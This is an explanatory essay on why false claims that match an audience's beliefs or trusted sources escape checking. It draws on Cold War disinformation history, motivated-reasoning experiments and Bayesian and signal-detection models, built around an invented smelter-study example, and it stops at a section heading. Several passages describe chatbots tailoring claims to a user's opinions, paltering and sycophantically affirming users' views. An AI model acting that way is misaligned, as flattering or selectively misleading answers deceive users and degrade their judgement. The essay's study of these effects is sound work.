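# How AI persuasion that fits an audience's trusted beliefs escapes scrutiny

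## What does it mean for a falsehood to exploit what people already trust?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Much of it is honest. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is wrong, and disinformation is misinformation spread on purpose. In *What's Old Is New Again*, the intelligence historian Calder Walton (2022) reserves "misinformation" for misleading material that a government issues openly, but psychologists generally use the broader sense.

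Misinformation can consist entirely of true statements. *The Psychology of Falsehood* (Nandi, Sundriyal et al., 2025), a survey of research on detecting misinformation, discusses the headline "A doctor dies after receiving the second dose of a vaccine". The headline was accurate, but it misled people because it left out the cause of death, the timing and the doctor's medical history. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and AI systems can do it too.

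A congruent falsehood is a false claim that fits what its audience already believes or the sources they already trust, while a contrarian falsehood contradicts what its audience already believes. A video arguing that the Earth is flat is contrarian for nearly everyone, and most viewers will doubt it without a fact-checker. A false claim that agrees with a person's politics, or with their understanding of the science, may not prompt the same doubt.

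Conversational AI makes the distinction matter more. Nandi and colleagues note that generative systems have made misleading text and images very cheap to produce, and a chatbot can pick up a user's opinions during a conversation and word its claims to suit them. Chatbots also tend to affirm a user's views whether or not they are warranted, which is known as sycophancy.

### One fabricated study, two audiences

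In an invented example, a smelter on the edge of a town gives off nickel dust, and residents disagree about a proposal to tighten the legal limit. Someone fabricates a study of the dust. No data exist, but the write-up has a plausible title, a claimed sample of 1,200 children and the name of a university. The forger prepares two versions. In the harm version, children who live within two kilometres of the smelter have twice the asthma rate of other children in the county. In the no-harm version, the two groups have the same rate, and the write-up ends with a warning that a tighter limit would cost jobs without improving anyone's health.

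The harm version is congruent for residents who favour regulation and contrarian for residents who oppose it, and the reverse is true of the no-harm version. Congruence depends on both the claim and the audience, so researchers can't judge it from the text alone and have to find out what each reader thought beforehand. A reader's starting belief is usually called their prior, which is how probable they think a claim is before seeing the new message. A resident who puts the chance that the dust causes asthma at 85% has a high prior for the harm version's claim.

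This story leaves open whether the dust harms children, and either version could be right about that. The falsehood in both is that a study found it, so a resident can be right about the dust and still be wrong about the evidence. The likely damage in that case is overconfidence. A resident who goes from 85% to 98% confident because of an invented study has undergone belief strengthening, which means moving further in the direction they already leaned rather than changing sides. Nandi and colleagues trace this distinction to William McGuire's 1969 work, which separated growing surer of an existing judgement from reversing it, and they report that people find the reversal harder.

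### Matching a belief and borrowing a source

A falsehood can draw on existing trust by two routes. On the belief route, the claim matches something the audience already believes, as the harm version does for supporters of regulation. On the source route, the claim carries marks of a source the audience trusts. The fabricated study might be laid out like a medical journal article and cite genuine references, or it might reach residents through the newsletter of an environmental group they belong to.

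In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) divide a source's credibility into expertise, the ability to give accurate information, and trustworthiness, the willingness to give it. A university's name on the nickel study mainly suggests expertise, while an allied newsletter, whose editors may know nothing about asthma, mainly suggests trustworthiness.

The same researchers ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the source. In November 2015 they showed Americans recruited online (final sample 1,776) four false and four accurate statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning. Some participants saw the statements with Trump's name and others saw them with no source, and all rated their belief from 0 to 10. Because the statements were the same, a difference in belief between the groups suggests an effect of the name. Republicans who supported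 Trump believed the statements more when they carried his name, and Democrats believed them less.

In ordinary life the two routes tend to overlap. People judge a source more credible when it seems to think as they do, as Swire and colleagues point out, so the outlets a person trusts will often be the ones that print claims they agree with. But the routes can conflict. If the harm version appeared in the local business association's newsletter, an opponent of regulation would read a claim that contradicts their beliefs in a source they trust. The definitions give no way to predict whether the belief or the trust would matter more, and an experiment that varies only the content of claims cannot settle the question.

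### Where a falsehood can be stopped

Scrutiny is any check by the reader, other people or automated tools that could expose a falsehood. It can happen at three points.

The earliest check is the reader's own. A resident who looks up the journal and finds no such article can reject the nickel study before believing it. Later checks may come from a sceptical neighbour, a reporter who rings the university, or fact-checking software. According to Nandi and colleagues, such software picks out claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, predicts whether each claim is true, and produces a justification. A wholly invented study would cause difficulty at the retrieval stage, since no record of it exists to confirm or contradict the write-up.

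The last chance to catch the falsehood is a later correction. The university announces that it ran no such study, the newspaper prints the announcement, and the resident reads it, perhaps weeks after repeating the asthma figure to friends. Correcting the claim at this stage is a different task because it means undoing a belief the resident already uses.

Researchers who study these points rely on four terms.

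Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants to reach. A resident who wants a tighter limit might criticise the sample in the version of a study that finds no harm, but overlook the identical sample in the version that finds harm. A person with no stake in the outcome may also question a surprising claim more closely than an expected one, but this isn't motivated reasoning because the person doesn't want a particular conclusion.

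The continued influence effect is a falsehood's continuing influence on a person's reasoning after they have read and understood a correction. A resident might fully accept that the nickel study was fabricated and still think first of the smelter when they hear that the local clinic is crowded. The effect does not require a political motive, and Swire and colleagues attribute it at least partly to how hard it is to revise a mental picture of how something happened.

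Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is separate from a general readiness to call claims true. Someone who calls every report about the smelter true will get all the true ones right but has no discrimination.

Response bias is a tendency to call claims of a certain kind true or false regardless of the facts. The bias can be political, as when a resident tends to accept any report that favours regulation.

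Some made-up figures show why the ability to tell true from false has to be kept apart from the readiness to accept a report. Suppose a resident who favours regulation accepts 80% of the true reports that support it and 40% of the false ones. For reports that oppose regulation, the resident accepts 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The gap is 40 points in both cases, so the resident tells true from false equally well on both sides, but accepts agreeable falsehoods twice as often. An experimenter who showed this resident only false reports might conclude that agreement had impaired the resident's judgement of truth, when it had only made the resident readier to accept a report.

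### The idea in propaganda studies

The idea that deception works best when it builds on existing beliefs is much older than chatbots. In *Propaganda: The Formation of Men's Attitudes*, published in English in 1965, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that propagandists have to use feelings and opinions their audience already has, because they cannot create them from nothing. His definition, which Open Textbooks' *Jacques Ellul* (2016) reproduces, makes the goal of propaganda "active or passive participation" by a mass of people in the actions of an organised group. On that definition, a propagandist need not convert anybody and can instead target people who already agree but stay at home. Ellul also thought that both the public and propagandists need propaganda, which implies that audiences create some of the demand for falsehoods that suit them.

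Ladislav Bittman gives a more practical account. He joined the Czechoslovak intelligence service in 1954 and became deputy commander of its disinformation department ten years later. He defected in 1968, took the name Lawrence Martin and later taught journalism students at Boston University, according to Sandomir (2018), in *Lawrence Martin-Bittman, 87, Master of Disinformation, Dies*. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Former Czech spy teaches ways to recognize disinformation*, Bittman defined disinformation as a manipulated message secretly introduced into an opponent's communication system to deceive the public or its leaders. Propaganda, by contrast, has an identifiable source and often uses the truth.

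*The dawn of disinformation*, in The New World, quotes Bittman's rule that to succeed, every such message "must at least partially correspond to reality or generally accepted views". In old age, he told the journalist Faye Flam in *A Fake-News Warning From a Former Propagandist* that a story should be at least 60, 70 or even 80 percent true. He said that even well-educated people will then accept the untrue part with few questions if it is plausible and reinforces what they believe.

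This advice mixes two things. A mostly accurate message is hard for anyone to refute, because most of what a checker looks up will be right, whereas a message that matches accepted views is hard to doubt only for people who hold those views. The thesis about congruent falsehoods concerns the match with belief, but Bittman's experience cannot show how much of a message's success came from that match and how much from its accuracy.

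Some forgers exploited trust in a source by imitating its documents. Sandomir recounts that Czechoslovak forgers copied American diplomats' signatures from Christmas cards. They also altered genuine papers. Bittman explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tactic* that a forger would take an authentic American document on an unrelated subject, keep parts of it and insert three or four incriminating paragraphs, so that the format still looked real.

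*Testimony of Lawrence Britt* (Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, 1971) describes an operation in which a falsehood got past all three points of scrutiny. "Britt" was a cover name, almost certainly for Bittman, since the recruitment in 1954, the deputy's post from 1964 and the defection in 1968 all match. In 1964 and 1965 the department in Prague forged three American documents meant to prove a conspiracy against Tanzania's leftist government, and agents leaked them to Tanzanian officials. The foreign minister presented them to the public as genuine. President Julius Nyerere hesitated, asked the Americans for proof and accepted their demonstration that the papers were forgeries. The press campaign continued because, the witness said, the newspapers did not want to believe the papers were forged. Several months later another forgery, passed to Congolese rebels, led to more stories in the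 African press.

The forgeries were cheap and, in the witness's word, "primitive". The witness thought they worked because many leftist politicians and journalists in Africa "wanted to believe" them and took too little care to check whether they were genuine. This is an early description of motivated reasoning weakening readers' own checks, and of a correction that changed little. According to the US Department of State's *Soviet Active Measures*, Soviet planners expected a prompt denial of any forgery that reached print, but calculated that the denial would never fully offset the damage.

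The same record also suggests that fitting an audience's beliefs is not enough to make a falsehood effective. During the 1964 American presidential campaign, the Czechoslovak service mailed several thousand copies of a leaflet attacking the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, as a racist. Largely in line with Bittman's rule, the leaflet mixed facts from American books and newspapers with sensational additions. The witness told the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee that it achieved little because it was "only a drop in the ocean" of existing hostility to Goldwater. Bittman also told Walton that the department aimed at "the agnostic middle" and left alone both committed believers and their opposites, although the committed would have been the best targets if agreement with the audience were all that mattered.

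The likeliest explanation is that a message can go unchecked without changing anyone's mind. Someone who is already certain will accept another agreeable story without looking into it, but the story will barely change their view. People in the middle have more room to move, and they may also hold a grievance that a message can build on. Walton describes the general Soviet strategy as amplifying such grievances, and quotes a 1985 CIA analysis about sending an audience "messages it wants to hear." This suggests that in the smelter town, the harm version might mainly sway residents who are mildly worried about the dust.

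This history may be unreliable because it rests heavily on defectors, who had some reason to present their old trade as effective and who judged their forgeries by how much press attention they drew. No one measured what readers believed before and after, or released an equally good forgery that contradicted readers' beliefs for comparison. Not all of Bittman's colleagues in the Soviet bloc shared the rule. Walton reports that a Hungarian defector, Laszlo Szabo, recalled instructions that a factual basis was preferable but that a good idea could be used without one.

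The propaganda literature therefore supplies a testable hypothesis. If two falsehoods are equally well forged and contain the same share of true content, readers and other people are less likely to catch a congruent one than a contrarian one, and a correction removes less of its influence. Each of these three claims could fail independently of the others. Readers might accept congruent falsehoods more often yet still tell true from false as well as they do on other material. Opponents of regulation might challenge the harm version within the hour. Corrections might work equally well on both versions of the nickel study, in which case the congruent one would pose a problem only because people seldom correct it.

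## Why do people check agreeable claims less, and is that a mistake?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people treat evidence for and against their beliefs, and most of their experiments find that people are less critical of evidence they agree with. It is less clear that this is a mistake. Someone with good reason to expect a claim to be true also has good reason not to spend long checking it.

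### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper reported the best-known experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They suspected that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and look for flaws in opposing evidence, a pattern they called biased assimilation. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against.

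Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result. A second card described the method, criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. One study compared states and the other followed murder rates over time. The experimenters switched which method went with which result, so a difference in ratings could not come from one method being better.

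The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online as part of a larger experiment. Participants' average ratings of how convincing the studies were are as follows.

| Who gave the rating | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 (24 people) | 1.4 | −1.8 |
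| Opponents, 1979 (24 people) | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, replication (50 people) | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, replication (68 people) | −1.5 | 0.7 |

All four groups found the agreeable study more convincing, and the result held more than thirty years later with very different participants. But saying that people take agreeable studies "at face value" overstates it. The 1979 opponents judged the opposing study harshly, but they weren't especially generous to the one on their own side, which they gave a nearly neutral score of 0.1.

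The experiment is better known for a second result, that mixed evidence seemed to strengthen people's existing beliefs. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. This result has held up much less well than the first. The students were reporting their own change of mind, which people may not do accurately. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial biased assimilation, with polarisation in the changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence really does move people from a moderate to a more extreme position, but infrequently.

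The 1979 design was also flawed because every student read both studies, so nobody could say what would have happened to a student who read only one, or neither. Guess and Coppock (2020) report in their appendix that they got almost the same results as the original when they copied its analysis. When they instead compared people randomly assigned different amounts of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, which suggests that a reader can call a study weak and still be persuaded by it.

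In the 1979 experiment, after seeing only the card that reported deterrence, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.3 points further towards it, and opponents said they had moved 0.4 points the same way. After reading the method and the criticisms, opponents said the deterrence study had moved them 0.9 points against capital punishment. The criticisms may have given them the means to dismiss a result they had partly accepted a few minutes earlier. This is tentative, because opponents in the replication reported moving slightly against capital punishment from the start.

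### What people do with an unwelcome argument

Lord and colleagues used ratings to infer how closely people scrutinized what they read. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) tried to observe scrutiny directly by timing readers and asking what went through their minds.

At the University of Michigan, 112 students filled out a questionnaire, and four to six weeks later 54 of them took part in the first experiment. These students read fourteen short arguments, one on each side of seven issues that included the death penalty, hitting children and parental consent for abortion. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argued that the death penalty should not be abolished because an executed person can never commit another crime. The researchers told the students to rate only how far the conclusion followed from the premise,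 whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the opposing argument about half as strong as the agreeable one. They took longer to read the opposing argument on all seven issues, though the difference was statistically reliable only on those five. The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. Two judges who did not know the students' opinions sorted these thoughts into supporting and refuting ones. On the same five issues, students who disagreed with a conclusion wrote significantly more refutations of it than students who agreed.

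Edwards and Smith explain this by how people search their memory. They propose that any argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If the argument agrees with those beliefs, the reader evaluates it and moves on, but if it disagrees, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against it. On the whole, the students recalled more when they disagreed with an argument. A simpler explanation, that people just know more arguments for their own side, doesn't account for this, because readers would then recall about the same amount whichever side they were reading.

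Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought such bare arguments were too mild to provoke much feeling. They took material on gun control and affirmative action from real campaigners, including the National Rifle Association and the civil rights organisation NAACP, and edited it to a similar length and difficulty. They tested 126 students at Stony Brook University in one study and 136 in a second. They repeatedly asked the students to be objective and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

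The average student spent only one or two seconds longer on an opposing argument, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who knew a lot about politics, or who felt strongly about the issue, spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50%) longer. In the second study, opposing arguments also drew far more written comments than agreeable ones, and almost all of those comments were hostile. The least informed students with the weakest opinions spent longer on arguments they agreed with. Checking agreeable claims less is therefore a habit of people who have both a position and the knowledge to defend it, so a falsehood aimed at people without firm views won't reliably benefit from this habit.

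Unlike the death-penalty experiment, this one measured opinions before and after the task. The most knowledgeable third of students held views on affirmative action that were about 27% more extreme after rating a balanced set of arguments. But no group took both opinion tests without reading the arguments in between, so the comparison that Guess and Coppock made isn't possible here.

The arguments in both experiments were ordinary opinions with no falsehood to catch, and the students couldn't look anything up, so their extra scrutiny consisted of recalling objections. This might do little to expose a forgery. An opponent of regulation who reads the invented nickel study may think of a healthy cousin who grew up beside the smelter and of other causes of asthma. The reader will reject the study, but neither thought would reveal that the university never ran it.

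### When people stop looking

A reader can also be lenient towards an agreeable claim by ending an investigation early. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes 1992 experiments in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test could detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so people in the second group appeared to have the deficiency. They watched the strip for much longer than the first group before they accepted the result.

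In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over information cards one at a time, stopping when they felt sure. The information made the student look unintelligent. Participants who disliked the student soon stopped, while those who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something better.

The test strip experiment shows that people stop sooner at a welcome answer, but it cannot settle whether they stop because the answer is welcome or because they expected it. Chance decided what green meant for each person, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because most people who feel well expect to be well. When white means illness, a strip that stays white is surprising as well as frightening, and a person with no hopes either way might also wait another minute.

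Taber and Lodge found a similar pattern in which arguments people choose to read. They showed students a board with sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it, and let them open eight. Politically knowledgeable students chose groups on their own side 70 to 75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. People who search this way will rarely come across an article showing that a claim they agree with is false.

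Expectations about a news outlet seem to matter too. Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe tested this in two experiments ("Partisanship and its effects on metacognitive effort, agreement, and misinformation detection", *Communication Research Reports*). According to Petrova's account in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (2026), participants chose an outlet from a list that marked each outlet's political lean. They then read a randomly assigned liberal or conservative story, containing deliberate misinformation, about mask mandates or critical race theory in schools. When the slant was what they expected from the outlet, partisans reported little mental effort, tended to rate the story as accurate and agreed with it. When the slant was unexpected, they reported more effort and were less likely to rate the story as accurate. The first experiment compared students who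 identified with a party to students who did not. The second compared strong and weak partisans among US adults, and strong partisans showed the largest differences.

Three problems limit this apparently direct evidence that readers check a story less when it fits a source they trust. First, people mostly choose outlets they agree with, so a conservative who found a liberal story on a conservative site was reading something that clashed with their own opinions as well as with the outlet. That disagreement alone could have lowered the accuracy ratings. Second, the experiments measured effort only indirectly, by asking people whether the story was surprising given its source and whether it matched their expectations. Third, every story contained misinformation, so the experiments can't separate a better ability to tell true from false from a general reluctance to say "true". Larger studies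 of news judgement set out to measure that difference.

In *Less Effort to Believe and More Effort to Disbelieve*, Tian, Willnat and Zhou (2026) surveyed 719 American partisans and recorded their response times, which avoids relying on people to describe their own effort. The study links the effort people put into judging a political falsehood to whether it suits their party and whether it matches the majority opinion around them. If the study is right, a resident whose neighbours all favour regulation has two reasons to accept the harm version with little checking.

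### Why a careful reader would also check less

Psychologists call this uneven checking "bias". But Taber and Lodge acknowledge that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article, because a considered opinion may deserve more trust than a new and possibly self-serving argument. Probability theory makes this defence more precise.

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a belief, and it is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 0.8, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. The revised odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

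Suppose the local paper reports that children near the smelter have more asthma than other children, and such a report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A resident who supports regulation starts with a probability of 0.8 that the claim is true, so the odds go from 4 to 12, and the new probability is 12/13, or 0.92. A resident who opposes regulation starts at 0.2, so the odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, and the new probability is 0.43. Both gave the report the same weight, but the supporter is now nearly sure of the claim, while the opponent still leans slightly against it.

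Now suppose that either of them could find out the truth for certain by phoning the university and reading the original study, and that the time this takes is equivalent to a tenth of the loss from believing a falsehood. The supporter has an 8% chance of that loss if they accept the report unchecked, so checking isn't worth the time. The opponent would run a 57% risk, so the opponent should check. With evidence this strong and a check that takes this much time, anyone who initially gave the claim a probability above 0.75 should accept the report unchecked.

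The opponent could also ignore the report, with a 43% chance of missing something true. Checking is still better if missing a truth is at least about a quarter as bad as believing a falsehood. If missing a truth does almost no harm, the opponent should ignore the report, and then neither reader checks it. This may be common in practice, because a person scrolling past an irritating headline seldom loses much by dismissing it.

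Under this policy, about one in thirteen of the reports that the supporter accepts without checking will be false. The supporter could lower that number only by making checks that are a greater burden than the errors. If the stakes were high enough that the burden of a check was only a twentieth of the harm from accepting a false report, the supporter should phone the university too.

The same reasoning applies to sources. Imagine a source that is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case it says "true" or "false" at random. A reader begins with even odds on which it is, and the source reports that a claim is true. If the reader had given the claim a probability of *p*, a reliable source would have made this report with probability *p*, and an unreliable one with probability one half. The reader's trust in the source therefore becomes

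*p* / (*p* + 0.5).

Trust starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.62 for the supporter, whose *p* is 0.8, and falls to 0.29 for the opponent, whose *p* is 0.2. A report from such a source is exactly three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, which could explain the figure in the previous example.

The effect carries over to whatever the source publishes next. Suppose it now makes a claim about the town's water, to which both residents give a probability of 0.5. The supporter should raise that probability to 0.81, and the opponent only to 0.64. The supporter trusts the source more on water because its asthma report agreed with that resident's beliefs, although neither resident has checked anything it said.

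This helps to defend the students in the death-penalty experiment. A study may have weaknesses that its summary leaves out, and a surprising result is some evidence that it does. It is harder to defend the students whom Edwards and Smith tested. They read arguments made up of one premise and one conclusion, with no source and no hidden method, and had to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise. Disbelieving the conclusion should not have affected that judgement, yet it roughly halved the ratings. In Bayesian terms, a reader who does this counts the prior twice, once as the starting point and again when marking down the evidence.

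Even growing disagreement can be rational. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) begins with the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Days later, 45% believed Ford, 33% believed Kavanaugh and 22% were unsure, and Democrats and Republicans had taken opposite sides. The poll did not measure how well anyone reasoned, but Freeborn and colleagues cite mathematical models in which fully rational people with different background beliefs disagree more after seeing identical evidence.

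For example, two residents each think there is a 50% chance that the dust is harmful. One thinks there is a 90% chance that the university's laboratory is honest, and the other, who believes campaigners fund it, puts that chance at 20%. Both assume that a dishonest laboratory reports the opposite of the truth. If the laboratory reports harm and both residents apply Bayes' theorem correctly, the first resident's estimate that the dust is harmful rises to 90% and the second's falls to 20%.

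### When somebody writes the claim to fit

All of these calculations assume that reports reach the reader for reasons connected with the truth. Otherwise, a report's fit with a well-founded belief is not a sign that the report is true. The assumption fails when a forger studies the audience first, as Ladislav Bittman's department did. The forger would have written the version claiming harm whether or not the dust harmed anyone, because supporters of regulation were going to like it.

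A few forgeries can be enough to make it a mistake not to check agreeable reports. Suppose a hundred reports of this kind reach the supporter in a year and 92 of them are true. If checking a report is a tenth as bad for the supporter as believing a false one, checking is worthwhile only when the risk of falsehood is above 10%, so an 8% risk does not justify it. If a forger adds three invented reports, 92 out of 103 are true and the risk is nearly 11%. The supporter should now check every report, but the forged ones look like the others, so the supporter can't tell that the risk has risen. The opponent was already checking and is largely protected.

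Supporters can misjudge how much to trust a source in a similar way. Here the random source is replaced by a flattering one that always tells readers what they expect to hear, as a sycophantic chatbot does, and the supporter again starts at even odds between that source and a reliable one. A reliable source would have made the agreeable report with probability 0.8, but the flattering one was certain to make it, so agreement should lower the supporter's trust slightly, from 0.5 to 0.44. A supporter who still assumes that bad sources are random will raise it to 0.62 instead.

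A flatterer's involvement also changes how confident the supporter should be in the claim. The agreeable report is then only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so the supporter's confidence should rise only to 0.89, not 0.92. The remaining 11% risk of error is just high enough to justify the phone call.

Whether it is a mistake to check agreeable claims less depends on how the claims reached the reader. As a general habit, checking them less saves a great deal of effort and lets through a tolerable number of errors. It does harm when someone manufactures claims to match the reader's beliefs, and the reader usually can't tell when that is happening. The people harmed most may be those whose beliefs are well founded, because they have the most reason to treat a claim's fit with their beliefs as a sign that it is true. For example, a supporter who cites a forged study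 at a public hearing will be embarrassed when the company's lawyer asks to see the data, even if the company's dust does cause asthma.

### Wanting a claim to be true, or expecting it

The rational account can explain a lot of lenient reading without assuming that readers want a claim to be true. The older explanation, motivated reasoning, starts from that desire. Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. People with accuracy goals want the right answer, whatever it is, and they think harder and pay closer attention. People with directional goals want a particular answer, and they choose the beliefs and methods most likely to produce it.

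In most experiments these explanations are hard to separate, because people tend to believe what they would like to be true. Edwards and Smith found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias. Their model does not include motive, however, and they left open whether a desire to undermine the argument triggers the memory search.

For some years, the strongest evidence that motive makes people check agreeable claims less came from a maths problem. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream users did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but at a glance the cream seems to work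 because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the labels for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

On the skin cream problem, people who were good with numbers did better. On the handgun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the liberals and conservatives who were best at math disagreed most. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively. A skilled reader works out the percentages when the first impression is unwelcome and accepts it without checking when it is welcome, just as people in the test-strip experiment waited longer when the result was unwelcome.

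The finding that political bias grows with numerical ability has not replicated well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce it in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, and neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. These failures undermine the claim that skill makes bias worse, but they do not rule out a simple tendency for people of all abilities to stop at an agreeable answer.

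Even a perfect replication would have left the cause uncertain. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, criticise the logic of the usual design, in which researchers randomly assign participants information that suits one party or the other, then attribute the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' reactions to political motives. But the parties also differ in what they already believe about the facts, and randomly assigning the message doesn't separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of political motives. A Republican who doubts that a handgun ban reduced crime may be defending the party, or may already have thought that such bans don't work.

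In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2024) avoided the problem with an experiment. Participants first answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change by giving the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or never did, and participants had to judge which.

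Participants judged "higher" and "lower" equally likely. A truthful source and a lying source would each have sent either message half the time, so the message should not have changed participants' trust in the source. The formula for trust given earlier yields the same answer when *p* is 0.5. But participants were more inclined to believe that a message came from the truthful source when it favoured their political side. Since the design had removed the influence of prior belief, this difference looks like the effect of motive.

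Thaler's experiment is the best evidence that wishes affect trust independently of prior beliefs, though it depends on participants stating their midpoints accurately. If a person gives a hasty number but suspects that the truth is higher, that prior belief also affects how they judge the message. The messages were also very unlike news, since they had no story or named outlet and participants had no chance to investigate them. The experiment therefore shows that motive can distort trust, but not how much of people's ordinary reluctance to check agreeable news comes from motive.

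Paying people for correct answers doesn't settle whether they favor agreeable claims in order to defend their beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi asked 76 participants in Rome to classify thirty news items each as true or false, with five euros for every correct answer on three items picked at random. They still tended to accept false items that suited their politics and reject true items that did not. Manghi notes that they may not have been defending their beliefs, since prior beliefs can also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence or what they notice. Someone trying hard to win the money would also rely on prior beliefs, because they would have little other information to use.

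Readers may also check agreeable claims less because they aren't thinking much. Talbert's *Motivated Reasoning and Cognitive Effort in Political News Information Processing* contrasts motivated reasoning with an older view that people misjudge political information because they put too little effort into it. On that view, a nudge to slow down should help. But it might not help readers who use the extra effort to defend their side, as Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students did with opposing arguments.

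The dispute matters less for the first stage of scrutiny than it might appear. Readers who expect a claim to be true see little chance that a check would find an error, and readers who want it to be true would rather not find one. Both kinds of reader accept the harm version without checking it, so a forger doesn't need to know which kind will read it.

Whether it helps to warn residents that someone is circulating forged studies designed to please them depends on which explanation is right. If people check agreeable claims less because they expect them to be true, the warning should help, because it gives them a reason to trust such claims less. If they check less because they want the claims to be true, the warning may have little effect on the claims they like, and they may apply it mostly to the ones they don't.

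A cleaner test would use people whose hopes and expectations conflict. For example, a smelter worker might suspect that the dust is harming the town's children but badly want it to be harmless, because a tighter limit could close the plant. This worker would welcome the no-harm version of the study but find it hard to believe. If expectations determine what people check, the worker will check the no-harm version and accept the harm version without checking it. If hopes determine it, the worker will do the opposite.

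## Are agreeable falsehoods harder to spot?

Readers who check agreeable claims less will probably believe more of them, both false and true, and may be no worse at telling the two apart. In dozens of experiments, psychologists have asked people to sort headlines into true and false. The results can show whether agreeing with a headline makes people worse at judging it or only more willing to believe it.

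### Separating judgement from leniency

Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell true headlines from false ones from the reader's willingness to call headlines true. It assumes that each headline seems more or less plausible to the reader. True headlines seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap a lot, because some true headlines sound absurd and some false ones sound ordinary. The reader sets a threshold somewhere on this scale and calls everything above it true. The wider the gap in plausibility between the typical true headline and the typical false one, the better the reader can tell them apart. A lenient reader sets a low threshold and so accepts more headlines of both kinds.

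Researchers estimate the two quantities from the share of true headlines that a reader accepts (H, for "hits") and the share of false headlines that the reader accepts (F, for "false alarms"). The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the measure of the threshold, which captures response bias, is

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 40% into −0.25. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The value of c is negative if the reader leans towards "true" and positive if they lean towards "false".

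For the resident in the earlier example, who favours regulation of the smelter, the two measures come out as follows.

| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 80% | 40% | about 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Disagreeable | 60% | 20% | about 1.1 | 0.29 |

The threshold alone makes the resident believe twice as many agreeable falsehoods as disagreeable ones. A mild prejudice is enough to produce this difference. If the resident thought that 58% of agreeable headlines and 42% of disagreeable ones were true, and considered believing a false headline as bad as rejecting a true one, these would be the best thresholds to use.

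The formula is needed because raw percentages can mislead. A reader who accepts 95% of true headlines and 55% of false ones also has a 40-point gap, but a d′ of about 1.5.

An experiment must include both true and false items to measure how well people tell them apart. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, Song, Suau and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,600 people in Spain and Britain how far they trusted three stories based on false narratives, such as the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type. Trust varied with readers' political ideology, but the study had no true stories for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether readers' ability to tell true from false also varied.

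### Equal discrimination, different thresholds

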